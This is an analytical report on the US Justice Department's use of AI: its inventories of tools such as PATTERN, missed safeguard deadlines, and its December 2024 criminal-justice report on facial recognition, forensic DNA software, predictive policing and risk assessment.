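The Bureau of Prisons assigns new prisoners to security levels using BRAVO Classification, a tool that predicts which of them are likely to break the rules. Another tool in the 2025 inventory, PATTERN, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend after release. The department classed PATTERN as high-impact and as one of its four "agentic" uses, meaning AI that can carry out tasks with some independence. According to FedScoop, the inventory lists July 2025 as the date PATTERN came into use.

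Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told FedScoop that such tools use factors that often lead to bias. Removing a sensitive characteristic such as race from the data does not solve this, because a model can use other variables that correlate with it. Hoffman-Andrews also warned that PATTERN could end up determining which prisoners get access to programmes and services.

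The department could largely settle the question of bias by comparing predicted with actual misconduct for different groups of prisoners, to see whether the tool overestimates the risk for some groups. But Vought dropped the separate requirement that agencies make such comparisons, which was the safeguard most relevant to the EFF's objection.

Hoffman-Andrews went further and called it "fundamentally problematic" for AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime, an objection that no test result could answer. But a prison has to assign each new arrival a security level, and staff who do this are also predicting behaviour. It would be fairer to compare the tool's errors with those of staff, and the department would need to publish test results before outsiders could do so.

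The minimum practices do not address some objections. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives uses machine learning to pick out "atypical" air travel. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that this encourages conformity, because a person can attract police attention merely by travelling in an unusual way. Even an accurate, well-tested tool would have that effect. Hoffman-Andrews asked whether defendants would have tools as good as the government's for searching evidence. The safeguards cover how the department tests and supervises its own AI, and do not provide any tools to the defence.

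The department's stated protections against misuse, such as corroborating a facial recognition match, may prevent some of the worst mistakes. They do less to address Stanley's broader concern that AI makes it cheap to sift through more video and personal data than anyone would pay people to examine.

The EFF objects to the tools but wants the government to keep publishing the inventories, without which critics would have known much less about the tools. It was among 13 groups that signed a letter urging the executive branch to preserve the inventories, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory*.

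### The April 2026 deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Energy Department had reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Justice Department did not reply and had not updated its inventory.

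The Department of Homeland Security was also late, but in July it published an updated inventory with most of the safeguard information filled in, FedScoop (2026) reported. *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (FedScoop, 2026) listed the Justice Department among the agencies that missed the deadline and reported that it had still not published such an update in August.

The FBI may have completed the work on its nine tools without publishing the results. Or it may have obtained waivers, which M-25-21 requires agencies to report publicly, though FedScoop found hardly any in use across the government. If it did neither, it should have switched the tools off. The department has not said publicly which of these happened, so its compliance with the most important rule in the system remains unverified.

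The FBI's list is out of date. Katie Noyes, the bureau's chief AI officer, said in August 2026 that it had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the January inventory, and that some would count as high-impact. Noyes said an internal board reviews each use and oversees testing, and that the bureau sends some back "to the drawing board". A spokesperson said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory, although the rules allow the FBI to leave out intelligence work. Because the inventory is annual, the bureau can use a new tool for many months before the public learns about it.

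## The December 2024 report on AI in criminal justice

The inventory covered only the department's own tools, but states and cities run most of American policing, courts and prisons. Biden had therefore asked, in section 7.1(b) of his order, for a report on AI across the whole criminal justice system. The department sent him an executive version on 29 October 2024, the order's 365-day deadline, and completed the 77-page final report on 3 December. The department's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) gives non-binding advice to police forces, courts, prisons and forensic laboratories nationwide.

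Monaco's main contribution was Justice AI, a series of six roundtables in 2024 with law enforcement agencies, civil society groups, AI companies and academics. The Civil Rights Division also held four exchanges with federal, state and local agencies, and the National Institute of Justice, the department's research arm, asked the public for written comments. The department did not explain which recommendations came from the roundtables, so it is hard to tell how much the roundtables influenced the report.

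The department defined AI broadly enough to include simple statistical formulas, and it acknowledged that most AI in criminal justice still consists of them. Much of its advice therefore concerns techniques that are decades old.

### Facial recognition and other surveillance

The department supported using AI for identification because software can compare faces, fingerprints and irises much faster than people can, and sometimes more accurately. The FBI's system holds more than 217 million fingerprint records and 67 million arrest photos. Licence plate readers, which produce billions of records a year, have helped police find violent offenders and abducted children. But the devices also misread plates and let police reconstruct a driver's past movements, so the department advised agencies to set rules on where to put cameras, how long to keep records and who may search them.

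The December 2024 report focused mostly on facial recognition. The software finds a face in an image, converts it into a numerical template, and scores how similar that template is to others. A one-to-one search checks whether two images show the same person, as when a federal prison verifies an employee at a door. Investigators mostly use one-to-many searches, which compare an unknown face with a database and return either a fixed number of candidates or all those above a certain score.

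The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested more than 350 algorithms for one-to-many searches. By 2024 they commonly missed fewer than 1% of the people they should have found, with a false positive rate of 3 in 1,000. The best algorithm in a 2017 NIST challenge missed 22%, though at a stricter false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

NIST tested facial recognition software mainly on well-lit, close-up images of people looking at or near the camera. That is a reasonable test for matching a booking photo to a driving licence. A surveillance camera may film someone from above, at a distance and in poor light, with part of the face hidden, so an algorithm that does well in NIST's tests may do much worse on such footage. NIST was reviving a test that uses video, but the Justice Department warned that it might not measure differences between demographic groups.

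Public reports had identified seven mistaken arrests associated with facial recognition, almost all of Black people. The department took this count from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Civil Rights Implications of the Federal Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), an investigation of three federal departments, including Justice. The true number is probably higher, because defendants may never learn that software led police to them. No one can calculate an error rate from these cases because there is no comprehensive public record of how often police use the technology.

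Seven cases are also too few to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software, but the pattern fits other evidence that many systems used in the United States produce more false matches for Black, Native American, Asian American and Pacific Islander faces. This is partly because software works best on faces like those in its training data. Some developers have greatly reduced these gaps in NIST's tests, but again on controlled images. Human review may not correct the remaining errors, because people are also less reliable at recognising faces of another race.

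When there were six known cases, 18 senators asked the department whether federal funding for facial recognition could violate civil rights law, according to Biometric Update's *Senators ask DoJ if federal facial recognition funding violates civil rights*. In its December 2024 report, the department recommended that federal agencies require testing for accuracy and bias as a condition of such grants. This could have been one of the report's most effective proposals, because local police can ignore advice more easily than grant terms, but the report itself did not impose this condition.

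#### Why a bigger database produces more false candidates

A larger database is more likely to contain the person police are looking for, but it also contains more people who look like them. Suppose a system wrongly gives a high score to one stranger in ten million. A search of 67 million photos would return about seven strangers, and a search of three billion would return about 300. An agency can raise the threshold or look only at the top few results, but the strangers who remain will be the closest lookalikes, who are the most likely to fool a human reviewer.

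The department added that databases of images scraped from the internet tend to have less reliable information about who is in each photo than government records do. It told agencies to consider carefully how a company had collected its images, but it did not advise against using services that rely on scraped images. Its own Marshals Service was using one of these, Clearview AI.

#### A match as a lead

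The Department of Justice advised police to treat a facial recognition match only as a lead. Without corroboration, a match cannot establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. A trained examiner, ideally from outside the case team, should review all the top candidates. Agencies could hide the software's scores and rankings so that examiners judge the faces for themselves.

This leaves open what counts as corroboration, since the resemblance that caused a false match can also mislead a witness. The department noted that at least one force, apparently Detroit's, bans line-ups based only on a facial recognition lead, but it did not recommend the ban to others. It called the issue complex and told agencies to write a policy on it.

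The department left several other disputed questions to agencies. Some agencies let investigators search whenever they like, while others require reasonable suspicion or probable cause. The department told agencies to choose a standard but didn't suggest one. It also let them decide when, "if ever", to search with a sketch or a photo of a lookalike, though it warned that such searches are more prone to error. An agency could adopt permissive rules and still follow much of this advice.

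The department also suggested that agencies measure how often facial recognition produces a lead they could not have got otherwise, and how often it directs investigators to the wrong person. These are probably the most useful figures on the subject. The FBI was well placed to provide them, but the report included none for the bureau's searches.

#### The department's own interim policy

In September 2023, GAO found that three Justice Department agencies had no policy specific to facial recognition and that a department-wide policy was behind schedule. The department announced an interim policy that December. In March 2024, it reportedly declined to testify at the Commission on Civil Rights' briefing on the technology. Commissioner Mondaire Jones called its absence "offensive", according to FedScoop's *Civil rights commissioner slams DOJ, HUD absence at facial recognition briefing*.

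The department then released written testimony describing parts of the policy, though it had not published the full text, Biometric Update's *DOJ says interim facial recognition policy prioritizes First Amendment rights* reported. The known terms are fairly basic:

- staff may not rely on a match alone as proof of someone's identity;
- activity that the First Amendment protects, such as protest, may not be the sole reason for a search;
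- people who use or approve the systems must have training.

The advice to other agencies was much more detailed, with recommendations on image quality, minimum scores, independent examiners and logs of every search. The interim policy may cover these too, but the public cannot check. In December 2024 the department still called the policy interim and cited its testimony instead of the policy itself. It is unclear whether a final version followed.

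### Forensic analysis

AI could make forensic science less dependent on an examiner's subjective judgment, and so more consistent. Its most developed use is probabilistic genotyping, which interprets DNA samples that are damaged or contain several people's DNA. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

> probability of the DNA findings if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the findings if an unknown person contributed instead

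A ratio of 10,000 means the findings are 10,000 times as likely if the defendant contributed as if the defendant did not. The odds that the defendant contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 10,000 to 1. Different programs can produce different ratios because they make different statistical assumptions.

The main risk is that a laboratory relies on a method that nobody has properly validated or can explain in court. The Department of Justice used the history of genotyping as an example. In 2016, a presidential science council found that studies supported the method for only some DNA mixtures, and that software vendors had been involved in most of those studies. Laboratories responded with joint studies, and vendors gave defence teams more access to their code. A 2021 NIST draft still found gaps, but the method is now better supported, largely because outsiders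 kept asking for evidence.

The department's clearest rule on forensics was that an AI system's output should not be the sole basis for a conclusion. A qualified examiner has to interpret it. Laboratories should also validate each tool before and after they start using it, on data not used to build it.

### Predicting crime by place and by person

Predictive policing can help a police department decide where to send a limited number of officers. Place-based tools forecast where crime will cluster, while person-based tools are meant to identify people likely to commit crimes or become victims of them.

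The central danger with both is a feedback loop. If two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime but one has more patrols, officers there will record more offences. The software then ranks that neighbourhood as more dangerous, and the force sends more patrols, which record still more offences. The data can appear to confirm a prediction that was wrong. The same can happen to a person. In one programme, police contact added points to someone's risk score, and a higher score led to more police contact.

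The department viewed place-based tools more favourably than person-based ones. It described programmes in Cincinnati, Dallas and other cities that combine crime maps with community projects, and noted that many person-based programmes, including Chicago's, had ended by about 2020 over doubts about effectiveness, bias and civil rights. But it did not recommend that police stop scoring individuals, which looks too cautious given the problems it had described.

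The report's best technical suggestion was that agencies consider removing data produced by police responses to earlier predictions, which would weaken the feedback loop between predictions and police data. It also recommended independent audits of models and source code, and barring officers with out-of-date training from using the tools.

Expensive software may not be worth the money. In a 2016 forecasting contest using data from Portland, Oregon, simple models were about as accurate as sophisticated ones. The results come from one city, but they support the department's view that what police and social services do with a forecast may matter more than which model produced it.

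### Risk assessment and the rule against trade secrets

Risk assessment tools estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or reoffend. Judges and officials use them for bail, sentencing, prison placement and parole. The Department of Justice argued that good tools can be more accurate and consistent than human judgment alone, and could identify people who are safe to release.

However, even a high score leaves a great deal of uncertainty. When California compared several bail tools, only about a sixth to a quarter of the people with the highest possible score were later arrested for a violent offence, so a judge who treated that score as a prediction of violence would be wrong about most of them.

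Fairness is harder still, because a tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a tool is equally accurate for two groups in the sense that 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend, and it flags 60% of all those who will reoffend:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
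| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. When groups reoffend at different rates, no adjustment to an imperfect tool can equalise every measure. The recorded rates may also be distorted, because tools often measure reoffending by arrests, which partly reflect where police patrol. The department suggested that charges or convictions may be less biased.

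These choices involve values as well as statistics, which is a good reason to make them in public. The department was unusually firm on this, saying that agencies should use a risk assessment tool only if the public can see how its prediction model works, which rules out tools whose core workings are hidden by trade secrets or other barriers. It also said agencies should reject any tool whose cut-off for "high risk" they cannot examine and change.

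When the government uses a model to help decide whether to lock someone up, that person's interest in checking the calculation should come before the vendor's interest in keeping competitors from copying the model. Requiring publication is also practical, since some tools, such as the Public Safety Assessment used for bail decisions, are already public.

The department did not extend the rule to facial recognition or forensic software. It asked instead for enough documentation to allow independent evaluation, or for laboratories to avoid restrictive licences where possible. A wider ban would have been awkward for the department because it could not inspect the code of most of the commercial AI it used.

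### What Garrett and Rudin had urged

In May 2024, seven scholars, including the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, answered the National Institute of Justice's request for comments. Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights* that AI used to produce evidence against defendants should be independently tested, open to examination by the defence, and interpretable, meaning that people can see what a prediction was based on. They said that anyone who wanted to use a "black box" in court should have to meet a high burden of justification.

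As an example of what secrecy can hide, the report cited Broward County, Florida, where officials reportedly spent years using a score designed for parole to judge defendants awaiting trial. It also cited a 2023 New Jersey appeals court ruling that prosecutors had to tell the defence about the design and operation of a facial recognition system and the databases it searched.

The department agreed with much of this. It recommended independent testing throughout, and its trade secret rule comes close to what the scholars wanted for risk scores. It also said that people should be notified when officials use such a score on them. But it set no specific rule for telling defendants that facial recognition had produced the lead in their case, saying only that AI use must comply with existing discovery obligations, which Garrett and colleagues had described as limited and unevenly enforced.

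The department told forensic laboratories to prefer interpretable models "when they can meet operational needs" and to weigh interpretability against accuracy. Garrett and colleagues denied that there was any trade-off between the two, and warned that explanations added to a black-box model afterwards may be wrong.

The scholars are probably right about many risk scores, which combine fairly few facts about a person, but the evidence is mixed. The department cited one study in which a complex model clearly did better at predicting missed court dates and another in which simple rules did just as well. Their claim is less certain for face matching, where recent systems use deep neural networks. But the case for testing and disclosure does not depend on it, because a defendant can challenge a system's error rate even if nobody can fully explain how the system works.

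### The twelve closing practices

The Department of Justice ended with twelve practices for any criminal justice agency that uses AI:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Compare AI with the alternatives; assign clear responsibility; catalogue AI uses; hire and train qualified staff |
| Before deployment | Write policies; check the training data; test in realistic conditions; assess and reduce risks; write separate policies for technologies such as facial recognition |
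| After deployment | Monitor and audit the system; review new uses; keep consulting the public |

The policies should ensure that AI output is never the sole basis for a high-impact decision, such as whether there is cause for an arrest or how long a sentence should be. This protection is weaker than it may appear, because a judge who looks at a risk score, briefly reads the file and agrees with the score has not relied on the score alone. M-24-10's safeguards applied once AI was a "principal basis" for a decision, which covers many more cases.

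The department also said that an agency must have a real option not to proceed with a tool, which may be the hardest advice to follow once the agency has paid for one.

The department described the report's closing recommendations as goals for its own AI too. Most of them repeated duties it already had under M-24-10 or steps it had set out in its compliance plan. But the statement covered only the closing chapter, so the department did not expressly adopt the trade secret rule or the report's detailed advice on facial recognition as goals.

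### Limits and later use

The report has no legal force. The department stated that the report was not government policy, that it created no rights, and that some recommendations might not suit some agencies. It also accepted that small agencies might be unable to carry out all of them. The country has some 18,000 police agencies, so a national rulebook was never likely. But because the report came with neither money nor penalties, its effect depends on agencies wanting to follow it.

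The report covers generative AI only briefly. It mentions that agencies were starting to use such systems and that AI can help detect deepfakes, but it has no chapter on generative AI and largely leaves the subject to future work. This was a serious omission even in 2024, because a system that drafts a police report can introduce a false statement into the evidence. The general advice on testing and human review still applies, but it does not explain how a police force should check a draft against what an officer saw.

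The department published the final report seven weeks before the change of administration, which left Monaco's office little time to promote it or build its recommendations into grants. Many of the recommendations also refer agencies to M-24-10, which Vought replaced four months after the report came out.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *DOJ Report on AI in Criminal Justice*, published in April 2025, called the department's report "a valuable resource" whose analysis did not depend on the revoked order. The council, a policy research organisation, mainly summarised the report for practitioners and did not test its claims.

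The Council on Criminal Justice also runs a task force on AI, chaired by Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of the Texas Supreme Court. Its 14 other members include police leaders, civil rights advocates, AI researchers and people who have been in prison. The research organisation RAND supports the task force's work. Two of the members had written research that the department cited, Kristian Lum on feedback loops and Alex Chohlas-Wood on risk assessment. The task force does not present its work as a continuation of the department's, so the overlap may just reflect a small field.

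The task force has produced a decision guide for agencies considering an AI tool and applied it to three hypothetical cases. The department had already covered the subject of one case, software that classifies prisoners. It had largely not addressed the subjects of the other two, which are police software that drafts reports from body camera audio and public defenders' use of general-purpose AI for research and drafting.
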